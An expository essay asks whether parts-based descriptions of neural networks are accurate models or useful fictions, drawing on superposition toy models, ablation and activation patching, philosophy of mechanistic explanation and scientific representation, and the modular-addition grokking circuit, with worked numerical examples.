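# Are modular and mechanistic descriptions of neural networks useful fictions or accurate models?

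## What it means to describe a neural network by its parts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and nobody can tell just by looking at the values how a trained network translates a sentence or recognises a dog. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out, usually by dividing the network into parts and assigning each part a job. For example, they might say that one neuron detects curves and that a handful of components picks out a name. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this work as reverse engineering, in which researchers decompose the network, guess what each component does, test the guess, and revise the parts or the guess if the test fails.

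Researchers who describe a neural network by its parts may mean literally that the network has those parts and that they have found them. They may instead be giving an *as-if description*, which they use because it helps, without claiming that the network has the parts it names. The difference matters because many networks spread each job over many neurons and use each neuron for many jobs, so a tidy list of parts may reflect the researcher's choices more than the network's structure. Philosophers of science have theories of how a model can represent a system that lacks the model's structure, but applying them here requires starting with what is inside a network.

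### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to get its output, called its *activation*. This function is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs 3 and 4, weights 2 and −1, and a bias of −1, the sum is 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, so the ReLU gives an activation of 1.

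Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer's activations, written as a list, form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A *direction* is a line through that space, and a *subspace* is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Neither has to run along the axes. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, distinguish the architecture that programmers specify (how many layers, how many neurons, which nonlinear function) from the structure that emerges in training. They argue that the learned structure is what needs explaining and that its working components need not be neurons.

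Most language models are transformers, which have a few more built-in components. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. That vector starts the *residual stream*, a running total at each token position, which Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare to a shared memory. Layers read from the stream and add to it. *Attention heads* move information between positions: a head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each token it can draw on, converts the matches into weights, and adds a weighted mix of "value" vectors from those tokens to the stream. *MLP layers* (for multilayer perceptron) consist of ordinary neurons and work on each position separately. At the end, the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every possible next token. Leaving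 out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k),$$

that is, the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have added so far.

The heads and MLP layers in this sum often can't be treated as parts that each have a job. Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same problem in attention heads, and conclude that whole layers are too coarse a unit, since some representations may span several of them. In the residual stream, the individual axes may mean nothing. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that one can scramble the axes of word vectors with an invertible matrix, undo the scrambling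 in the weights that follow, and get an identical model whose axes are totally different. Inside an MLP layer the axes do matter, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. This makes training more likely to line up meaningful quantities with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

### Mechanisms, modules and Simon's building

A *mechanism* is a set of parts whose activities and organisation together produce a behaviour. Organisation distinguishes a clock, whose wheels can't swap places without affecting how it runs, from a heap of sand, which weighs the same however its grains are arranged. A *mechanistic description* of a network names its internal parts, what each does, and how they interact. A *module* is a part that does one job and that an experimenter can disturb without much affecting the other jobs. A mechanism can lack modules if its parts depend heavily on one another.

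The classic account of when a system really has separable parts comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon. Simon imagined a building whose outside walls let no heat through. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and poorly insulating partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at roughly the same temperature, though the rooms may still differ a great deal. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and affects them in the long run only through its average temperature.

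Simon called such systems *nearly decomposable* and expressed the idea with a matrix of the rates of heat flow between every pair of cubicles. When cubicles from the same room are listed next to each other, all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small bound ε. Fewer systems qualify when ε is smaller, so having parts is a matter of degree.

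A neural network's architecture has no such walls, since every neuron in an ordinary layer feeds every neuron in the next. Any weak boundaries must come from the learned weights, and they may appear only along directions that span multiple neurons, as in one recurrent network discussed later. A network that runs once from input to output has no "long run" either, so the practical test is to interfere with one candidate part and check whether the network can still do its other jobs.

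Simon also raised the question behind this debate, which is whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it looks hierarchic because everything else escapes them. He declined to settle it, but he thought real hierarchy was at least half the truth, because complex things evolve much faster from stable sub-assemblies. That argument doesn't automatically apply to neural networks, since training adjusts the weights together rather than joining finished pieces.

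### Features, circuits and three things in two neurons

If neurons are the wrong parts, the usual replacement is the *feature*, a property of the input that the network is said to represent, often as a direction in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers call features: single neurons, directions, the nodes of circuits, and the elements found by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break activations into candidate features. A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. In the standard small example, two attention heads complete a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The earlier head marks "Sally" as the token that followed "Aunt", and the later head uses that mark to copy "Sally" as the prediction.

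A representation is *distributed* when a pattern over many neurons carries information that no single neuron carries alone. Brains seem to use distributed representations too. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which analysts could still decode the details of a task from the remaining neurons after excluding the individually selective ones.

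*Superposition* is a particular hypothesis about distributed representations: a layer stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues studied it in a very small network that squeezes a list of features *x* into fewer neurons, $h = Wx$, and then tries to recover the list with $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. Take three features, A, B and C, and two neurons, and leave the bias *b* at zero. Point the three features in directions 120 degrees apart, like the blades of a wind turbine:

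- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature back out, the network takes the dot product of the activation vector with that feature's direction and applies the ReLU.

| Features present | Neuron outputs | A, B, C before the ReLU | A, B, C after the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
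| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5s are *interference*. The directions overlap, so A's presence shifts the readings for B and C. When only one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and the feature is recovered perfectly. When two are present, each is recovered at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the output is the same as when none are present.

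Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each of the three features appears independently in 5% of inputs, only about 5% of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one, compared with 57% if each appears in half of all inputs. The ReLU is also essential. For a purely linear network, the loss that Elhage and colleagues derive includes a penalty for every feature left out and for every squared overlap. With three equally important features, dropping one adds 1 to the loss, while the three-way arrangement adds six squared overlaps of 0.25, or 1.5. Shrinking the arrows lowers that to 1 at best, which is no better than dropping a feature.

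Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

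Superposition occurs in toy networks. In large language models it remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. They cite work showing that polysemantic neurons, which the hypothesis predicts, can arise even when a network has enough neurons for every feature. The idea has also had an as-if element from the start. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of a network as noisily simulating a much larger, sparser one, and their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

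### Ablation and activation patching

The basic way to test a claim about a part is to interfere with it. In *ablation*, the experimenter runs the network but overwrites one component's output with zeros, or with its average over a dataset, and observes what the network no longer does correctly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning as an activation.

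*Activation patching* is more selective. To find where a model handles the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome, an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one activation with the saved one, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this layer by layer shows where the swap affects the scores. The two prompts differ only in the landmark. Patching from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead show where the model handles the language of the prompt.

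The direction of the swap also matters. Copying activations from a normal run into a corrupted one tests whether a component is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour, while copying from a corrupted run into a normal one tests whether it is *necessary*. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give opposite results. If a behaviour requires both A and B, corrupting A in a normal run breaks it, but restoring only A in a corrupted run doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, corrupting A has no effect, but restoring A brings the behaviour back. Real models contain either-or arrangements like this. When an experimenter ablates one attention head, a backup head may take over, and in one measurement the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A component can therefore look much less important than it normally is. The results also hold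 only for the kinds of prompt tested, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that changing the corruption method or the metric can change the conclusion.

Even a clean result shows that a component matters without showing what it does. Hu and colleagues give the example of a song region in the zebra finch brain. Briefly silencing the region stops the bird singing at once, yet destroying it causes only a temporary deficit. The brief silencing disrupts downstream circuits as well as the region's own function.

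The two-neuron network shows how a test can mislead in the other direction. Suppose we present one feature at a time and count it as detected if its reading is above 0.6. Setting neuron 1 to zero eliminates the reading for A, while B and C drop to 0.75 and still pass. Setting neuron 2 to zero instead leaves A unchanged, but an input of either B or C now gives 0.25 for both, so neither is detected. Psychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*, in which removing one part harms only one task and removing another part harms only a different task. The standard inference is that there are two modules. But neuron 1 carries information about all three features, and the test missed its role in detecting B and C only because their reduced readings were still above 0.6.

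### Three questions that get confused

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls features a core working assumption of the field and proposes that philosophers help distinguish real empirical roadblocks from "mere artifacts of explanatory schemes". Much of the confusion comes from treating three questions as one.

Whether a network has parts is a question about the network alone. In Simon's terms, the question is whether its activity can be divided so that interactions are strong within the divisions and weak between them. A mechanistic realist, who holds that a network implements one particular algorithm, expects definite parts, though not necessarily weakly connected ones. A network might also have no useful division at all.

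A network can have parts even if a given description gets them wrong. Rotating the three arrows in the example by 30 degrees preserves all their overlaps, so the network still gives the same output for every input. But C now lies along a neuron's axis, and the ablation test identifies a separate module for C instead of A. The same problem arises in larger networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that many incompatible circuits can remain after selecting for both minimality and *faithfulness* (how closely an explanation matches what the network does, by a stated measure). In one of its examples, a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

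Whether a description helps depends on what someone wants to do with it. Sharkey and colleagues allow that even confused concepts can be useful in practice. A true description isn't necessarily useful either, since a printout of every weight is perfectly accurate but helps almost nobody.

Success on the last question is the easiest to demonstrate, and people often treat it as an answer to the other two. A researcher who steers a model by pushing its activations along some direction has shown that the direction is useful for controlling the model. The researcher needs separate evidence to show whether the model itself uses that direction, alone or along with several others.

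### What would count as an accurate model

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) ranks claims about features by the evidence they need. The claim that some decoder can extract information about the feature from the activations needs the least. Claims that intervening on the feature changes behaviour through the proposed pathway need more. The claim that the account predicts "internal and behavioral counterfactuals it was not fitted to", meaning the results of interventions not used to build it, needs the most.

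That top grade is the right basis for a standard, but it needs two additions. A description is an accurate model of a behaviour if interventions on the parts it names have the effects it predicts, both inside the network and at the output, on cases that weren't used to construct it. First, it must also beat rival descriptions that use different parts. If rivals do equally well, the evidence supports only what they have in common. Second, adding detail should reduce any remaining error without replacing the list of parts. This allows for *idealisation*, a deliberate distortion that keeps a model simple. For example, a model that treats Simon's rooms as perfectly insulated is slightly wrong about the insulation but still identifies real rooms.

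A *useful fiction* supports good predictions or interventions within some range, but it fails one of these demands or hasn't been tested against it. The term covers unproven descriptions as well as false ones, so a description can move from useful fiction to accurate model after a later experiment. Either label always applies to a particular behaviour and level of precision. For instance, a description may be accurate about which components matter but a fiction about what they do.

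The description of the two-neuron network as three overlapping directions correctly predicts its readings for single features, for combinations, and after either ablation. The description as two separate modules correctly predicts which single features survive which ablation, and someone who only ever saw one feature at a time could rely on it. But it also implies that the network should detect both A and B when they occur together, because different modules handle them. The network detects neither, because each reads 0.5, which is below the detection threshold.

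## How a model can treat a system as a mechanism when it is not one

The two-module description of the two-neuron network, with one neuron for A and the other for B and C, correctly predicts the results of ablations even though the network doesn't divide its work that way. Physicists similarly calculate a planet's orbit as if all its mass were at a single point. Philosophers of science disagree about what such models are and why they work, partly because they use "mechanism" to mean several different things.

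### Mechanisms and representations of mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Mayhem* (2025), the philosopher Eric Hochstein distinguishes mechanisms in the world from representations of them (usually models) and from mechanistic explanations, which answer a why-question by referring to a mechanism. A heart is a mechanism, and a diagram of its valves is a representation. A doctor who uses the diagram to tell a patient why she is short of breath is giving an explanation. Unlike the heart, the diagram can be inaccurate and the explanation can be bad.

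Some philosophers say that the mechanism itself is the explanation. On this view, a cut brake line explains a car crash, whatever anyone says about it. Critics reply that an explanation must answer a question, which a brake line can't do. Hochstein thinks the dispute is mostly about words. Carl Craver, a leading defender of the first view, distinguishes the mechanism from the text that describes it and from the act of explaining it to someone. Both camps judge a description by whether it identifies the right causes.

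In *One mechanism, many models*, Hochstein (2015) distinguishes representing a system *as* a mechanism from producing a representation *of* a mechanism. To represent a system as a mechanism, a scientist identifies its parts, their arrangement, what they do to one another and the behaviour that results. A representation of a mechanism only has to give some information about a system that is in fact a mechanism. A graph of how quickly people forget a list of words can do that without showing any part of the brain.

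Philosophers have used two tests for mechanistic explanation, and Hochstein argues that both fail. The first requires a model to represent the system as a mechanism, which is too strict because a single model rarely covers everything. Hodgkin and Huxley's 1952 model of the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell, described the currents mathematically but did not identify the structures that produce them. A 1972 model of the cell membrane described its proteins and lipids but not the pulse's dynamics. The second test is too lenient because a model passes if it rules out some possible mechanisms. Any record of a brain's inputs, outputs and timing does that, so every model of the brain would pass, including those that get its structure completely wrong. Hochstein concludes that a mechanistic explanation is usually spread over a set of models, some of which contradict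 each other.

A model can represent a system as a mechanism even if the system isn't one. In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) distinguish what a model portrays from what it stands for. Maxwell's model of the ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light, portrays an ether but stands for nothing, because there is no ether. The Chicago police have used epidemiological models, which portray epidemics, to stand for crime. Similarly, a model that portrays interacting parts can stand for a system that lacks those parts. It is harder to explain how anyone could learn about the system from such a model.

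### Do a model's variables have to match real parts?

David Kaplan and Craver would expect such a model to explain little. Under their "models-to-mechanisms mapping" (3M) requirement, the variables in a successful explanatory model correspond to components, activities, properties and organisational features of the mechanism behind the behaviour. The dependencies between the variables must also correspond to causal relations between the components. Hochstein notes that Kaplan meant this as an ideal to guide modellers.

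The two-module description satisfies the first clause but not the second. Each of its modules corresponds to a real neuron, but the description leaves out the first neuron's effect on the readings for B and C.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher of neuroscience, objects that some models explain better because they ignore the mechanism. Her main example is contrast normalisation, a computation in the visual cortex that divides a cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours. The neuroscientists Matteo Carandini and David Heeger find this computation in many brain systems and species, and doubt that a single mechanism produces it in all of them. Chirimuuta argues that the model explains why such different circuits behave alike by showing that the computation encodes information efficiently. Adding the wiring of one animal's cortex to the model would, on her view, hide what the circuits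 share.

Psychologists' models raise a similar problem because they often divide the mind into components, such as short-term and long-term memory stores, that may not match any division of the brain. Daniel Weiskopf argues in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* that these models can still meet the ordinary standards for good models and explain psychological phenomena well. On this view, a model can have components without being mechanistic, because its components need not be parts of the underlying mechanism.

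Kaplan and Craver reply that they never asked for every detail, only the relevant ones. They regard the normalisation model as an abstract mechanistic explanation whose omissions limit what it can explain. Mark Povich extends this defence to psychological models with variables that match nothing in the brain, arguing that they help researchers find and sharpen questions about mechanisms. This concedes too much, because a badly wrong model can also help sharpen questions, so the defence brings back the test that almost any model passes.

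Lauren Ross offers a more useful comparison with the *pathways* that biologists often describe, such as the steps by which a signal gets from a cell's surface to its genes. A pathway is like a road map, which shows that two places are connected but not how the road was built. According to Hochstein, Ross thinks this omission is part of what makes a pathway explanation good. Many circuit diagrams of neural networks resemble pathways, because an arrow from one attention head to another often shows little more than that the first affects the second.

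Hochstein's solution is to separate what a model contains from what its users know. A computation may be efficient on one kind of circuit but not another, so scientists need to know something about the circuit before they can trust an explanation based on efficiency. But they don't have to put that knowledge in the model. This seems right, and it applies to pathways too. A diagram may reasonably leave out how one component affects another, but someone has to investigate how it does so to find out when the diagram will stop working.

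### Brains without separable parts

Michael Silberstein's objection applies to brains themselves as well as to models of them. In the passages that Hochstein quotes, Silberstein describes the brain as a set of overlapping networks whose large-scale pattern of connections constrains what it can do. Many different arrangements of cells and chemicals can produce the same pattern. Researchers therefore can't explain the brain just by locating its parts and working out how they interact. Silberstein thinks mechanists must either admit that much of neuroscience isn't mechanistic or loosen the definition of "mechanism" until it covers almost everything and we learn almost nothing from calling something a mechanism.

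Hochstein answers that localisation and decomposition are methods for learning about mechanisms, not features of the mechanisms. Contemporary mechanists allow a component to be spread across a system or to depend on context. They also don't expect to predict the behaviour of a whole from its parts in isolation, because the organisation of the parts is essential to a mechanism.

This is correct about the word "decomposition", but it doesn't answer the objection. Decomposing is a method, while being *decomposable* is a property of a system. In Simon's building, the rates of heat flow between cubicles depend on the walls, and those rates are why dividing the building into rooms works. Silberstein could restate the objection as a claim that interactions in the brain are too strong and too widespread for a similar division, which measurements would have to settle. Hochstein comes close to accepting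 this by treating the brain's degree of modularity as something researchers have to discover.

The charge of triviality is harder to assess because "mechanism" has no fixed meaning. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a lineage of related uses with no common essence. Hochstein compares mechanisms to dynamical systems. Nearly everything changes over time, so nearly everything is a dynamical system, but most sets of differential equations still misdescribe any particular system. Similarly, even if everything were a mechanism, scientists would still have to find the right description of each one.

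One possible minimum requirement for a mechanism, which Hochstein discusses, is that swapping its parts must change its behaviour, as it does with the wheels of a clock. Suppose we swap the incoming weights of the neurons in the two-neuron network and leave their outgoing weights alone. An input of A now produces the activations (0, 1) instead of (1, 0), and the network outputs 0 for A and 0.87 for B. Its organisation matters, so it counts as a mechanism by this requirement.

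But nearly every trained network would pass this test, so we learn almost nothing by finding that a network is a mechanism. Describing the particular mechanism is still a substantial claim, and the two-module description failed when A and B occurred together. Hochstein's answer therefore keeps mechanistic explanation from being trivial only if experiments can rule out wrong descriptions, and it doesn't guarantee that only one description will remain.

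### How a model supports claims about its target

Nguyen and Frigg call their theory of representation DEKI, after its four conditions: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. It explains how people can learn from models that differ greatly from what they stand for. Their main example is a shipbuilder who tows a 1:100 model of an ocean liner through a tank to find out how powerful an engine the real ship needs.

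The model *denotes* the ship, meaning it stands for it as a name stands for a person. It also *exemplifies* some of its own properties, meaning it has them and, in this setting, refers to them. A colour card in a paint shop exemplifies its colour but not its weight, and the model in the tank exemplifies its resistance to the water but not its paintwork.

A *key* converts the exemplified properties into properties that the ship might have, and the conversion is often far from obvious. William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer, found that a ship and its scale model make the same wave pattern when the ratio of their speeds is the square root of the ratio of their lengths. To learn about the ship at 20 knots, the shipbuilder therefore tows the 1:100 model at 2 knots. At those speeds, the resistance from making waves is proportional to the amount of water each vessel displaces, which is a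 million (100 × 100 × 100) times greater for the ship. One newton of this resistance in the tank therefore corresponds to a million newtons at sea, whereas multiplying by the scale would give a hundred. Froude calculated the friction of the water separately.

Finally, the shipbuilder *imputes* the converted figure to the ship, that is, claims that the ship has that resistance. The claim may be false. Nguyen and Frigg distinguish representing something from representing it accurately. An empty barrel can represent the ship if a shipbuilder uses it that way, though probably badly.

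A circuit diagram of the two-neuron network could have two boxes, B and C, and an arrow from B to C labelled −0.75. No bounded part of the network corresponds to either box, because the directions for B and C overlap and each involves both neurons.

The label comes from a patching experiment. The network's activation has a component of 1 along B's direction when the input is B alone, and −0.5 when the input is C alone. The experimenter runs the network on C, replaces the −0.5 with 1, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. This lowers the reading for C from 1 to 0.25.

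The diagram denotes the network, and it exemplifies the arrow and its label. Whether the user ends up with a true claim depends on the key. (The readings below are those before the ReLU.)

| Key | Claim about the network | Is it true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label is the effect of this patch on an input of C alone | The reading for C falls by 0.75 | Yes |
| The label is the effect of this patch on any input that contains C | The reading for C always falls by 0.75 | No. If A is also present, it falls by 1 |
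| The label divided by 1.5, the size of the patch, is the effect per unit | Each unit added along B's direction lowers the reading for C by 0.5, on any input | Yes |
| Each box is a separate component | Box B is inactive when B is absent, and removing it doesn't affect C | No. An input of C alone gives −0.5 along B's direction, and setting that to zero lowers the reading for C to 0.75 |

The same diagram therefore supports both true and false claims about a network that has no bounded part corresponding to either box. Some of the true claims are broad, since the per-unit key covers every input, while the first key covers only one. A researcher who always used the first key would never be wrong, but the diagram would then only record one experiment.

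People easily use the wrong key without noticing. Nguyen and Frigg mention the naive user of the London Underground map who assumes that distances on the map match distances between stations. Someone used to electronics might read the white space between two boxes as insulation. The separate-component key can also fail at denotation, because box B denotes nothing if the network has no such part.

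In DEKI, Nguyen and Frigg let scientists choose the key, drawing on theory, evidence and their purposes. That flexibility lets the theory cover ships, maps and economies, but it would also let a researcher choose a key after seeing the results so that the diagram counts as true. Researchers can guard against this by stating the key before running the test.

One of their keys, which concerns limits, is especially relevant to modules. A stunt planner who calculates how fast a car must go to jump a half-open drawbridge can safely ignore air resistance if the car's path approaches its path in a vacuum as air resistance approaches zero. Such a limit is *regular*. A limit is *singular* if what happens at exactly zero differs from what happens arbitrarily close to zero, and then the idealised model can be badly misleading.

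Treating weakly connected parts as completely separate assumes a regular limit, meaning that the system's behavior approaches that of separate parts as the connections weaken. In Simon's building, a model with perfectly insulated rooms predicts the temperatures over a single afternoon well if little heat leaks between the rooms, and the prediction improves as the leak shrinks. But the model gets the final temperatures wrong, because even a tiny leak eventually brings the rooms to the same temperature, while perfect insulation never does.

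### Models as fictions

A mechanistic description can be called a "useful fiction" in two senses, which Frigg (2010) distinguishes in *Fiction in Science*. In one sense, a statement is a fiction if it is false, and an object is a fiction if it doesn't exist. This includes both fraudulent results and suppositions that everyone knows are false but keeps because they help. For example, thermodynamics relies on infinitely slow changes, even though a change that slow would be no change at all. Scientists don't always know that they are using a fiction. Niels Bohr proposed that electrons orbit the nucleus along definite paths. Quantum mechanics eliminated these paths about a decade later, but some philosophers argue that they still have a role in explanations.

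In the other sense, a text is fiction if its readers are supposed to imagine what it describes rather than take it as a report. Literature is the standard case. A historical novel is fiction even though it can contain plenty of true statements, and an inaccurate news report isn't a novel. Frigg argues that most scientific models work this way. A physicist who says "consider two perfect spheres" is inviting colleagues to imagine a system and work out what would happen in it.

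Frigg explains this with Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. Children playing in a wood may agree that tree stumps are bears. If they also assume that these bears behave like real ones, it follows that they should keep their distance, though nobody made that a rule. In Newton's model of the sun and the earth, physicists stipulate two spheres and a gravitational force, and the laws of mechanics imply that the earth moves in an ellipse. An imagined system can therefore surprise its inventors, and they can compare the results with the real system. Particle physicists sometimes work out a scenario in detail before asking whether anything in nature matches it. A researcher can likewise study an imagined network of a few labelled parts while leaving open whether the real network has them.

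The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger developed the as-if idea in his habilitation thesis of 1877 and published it in 1911 as *The Philosophy of As-If*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Vaihinger*, he held that thought evolved to help organisms find their way around, not to copy reality, so the most convenient picture of the world will be false in places. Some of the fictions he described merely depart from reality, such as treating the earth as a point, which works because the earth's size has a negligible effect on its orbit. Others contradict themselves, such as an atom that occupies space but has no extension.

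Vaihinger distinguished fictions from hypotheses, which aim to describe reality. He also denied that an idea's usefulness makes it true, and said this was how he differed from the pragmatists. Concluding that a model uses a direction because we can steer the model along it is the kind of inference he rejected.

Vaihinger's contradictory fictions are harder to defend, since in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. The philosopher Anthony Appiah suggests that Vaihinger had in mind the use of several incompatible models by people who know which conclusions to draw from each, or in DEKI's terms, who know the keys. This reading doesn't fit Vaihinger's atom example, where the contradiction lies within a single model.

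Weinert (2016), in *Hypothetical, not Fictional Worlds*, objects that comparing models with literature overlooks how scientists correct them. An astronomer can start with circular orbits, then replace them with ellipses and add the moons to make the model more realistic, whereas nobody improves Thornton Wilder's play *Our Town* by checking it against an actual town. Weinert therefore prefers to say that models describe *hypothetical* worlds. A model treats a system as if it consisted only of certain components and relations, and scientists can later add what was left out.

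This is true of many models, but some scientists have used constructs that they never meant to correct in this way. Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals*, discusses the imaginary fluid that Maxwell used to study lines of force. Maxwell called it "merely a collection of imaginary properties" and denied that it was even a hypothetical fluid. Bohr's orbits don't fit the pattern well either, because physicists replaced them instead of gradually making them more realistic. Weinert's objection also does little to weaken Frigg's account of imagination, because people can imagine a system first and correct it afterwards.

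Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have an overly idealised picture of how scientists correct idealisations, and that scientists can justify an idealisation without fully reversing it. They propose looser standards for how close a model must come to a more realistic one.

The list of parts has to stay the same when we correct the description, as it does when we add heat leaks to Simon's rooms. The two-module list fails this test. The neuron that supposedly handles only A supplies a quarter of the reading when the input is B or C alone, so we can't call it a module for A in a corrected description.

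## A small network that adds numbers on a circle

The two-module list broke down when corrected, but researchers' description of a larger network has held up much better. This network receives two whole numbers *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1, and outputs the remainder after dividing their sum by *p*. This is addition modulo *p*, which works like a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens with no order or size, so the task amounts to completing a table of *p*² entries after seeing some of them.

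Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on this task. They set *p* = 113 and used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. They then worked out from the network's weights how it adds.

### Addition as rotation

Choose a whole number *k*, called the frequency, and place each number *n* on a circle at the angle 2π*kn*/*p*. Adding two numbers now means adding their angles, and passing a full turn takes care of the remainder. Writing *w* for 2π*k*/*p*, the algorithm has three steps:

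1. The embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, supplies the cosine and sine of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them using the identities cos *w*(*a*+*b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and sin *w*(*a*+*b*) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*.
3. The output weights give each candidate answer *c* the score cos *w*(*a*+*b*) cos *wc* + sin *w*(*a*+*b*) sin *wc*, which equals cos *w*(*a*+*b*−*c*). This reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer.

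With *p* = 5 and *k* = 1, each unit is 72 degrees, so *a* = 3 lies at 216 degrees (cosine −0.81, sine −0.59) and *b* = 4 at 288 degrees (cosine 0.31, sine −0.95). The identities give a cosine of (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81 and a sine of (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59. That is the point at 144 degrees, where 2 lies. The scores for *c* = 0 to 4 are −0.81, 0.31, 1, 0.31 and −0.81, so the answer is 2, the remainder when 7 is divided by 5.

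One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer among five numbers, but not among 113. With *k* = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as high as the right one. With *k* = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at those two frequencies, but −0.651 at *k* = 52. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, and only the right answer scores high on all of them.

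### Evidence from the weights, from ablation and from training

Nanda and colleagues found the frequencies with a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six had much weight in the embedding, and later layers significantly used just five (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The map from neurons to output scores needed only ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five. The waves in *a* + *b* that the algorithm requires explained 93% to 98% of the variance in activity along these directions.

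Ablation shows that the network also depends on these waves. The table gives the loss, the error that training reduces, after various changes.

| Change to the network | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted waves of a single frequency | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the MLP activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
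| Remove the ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

A loss of 5.27 is worse than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it.

The same description worked for four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each network used its own set of three or four frequencies, such as 2, 9, 19 and 31 in one and 40, 44 and 53 in another. Removing a network's own frequencies raised its loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing all the others instead lowered the loss. Nanda and colleagues had to read the frequencies off each network's weights, but the rest of the description still applied.

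Nanda and colleagues also used the description to find gradual changes during training that accuracy alone didn't show. Networks on this task show *grokking*: they fit the training pairs early, fail on unseen pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then improve abruptly. The researchers took the five frequencies from the finished network and measured how much earlier versions relied on them. Until epoch 1,400, the network memorised its training pairs without using these frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, performance on unseen pairs stayed poor, but removing the five frequencies increasingly hurt performance on the training pairs. The loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly only after that, as *weight decay* (a pressure in training towards small weights) removed the memorised solution.

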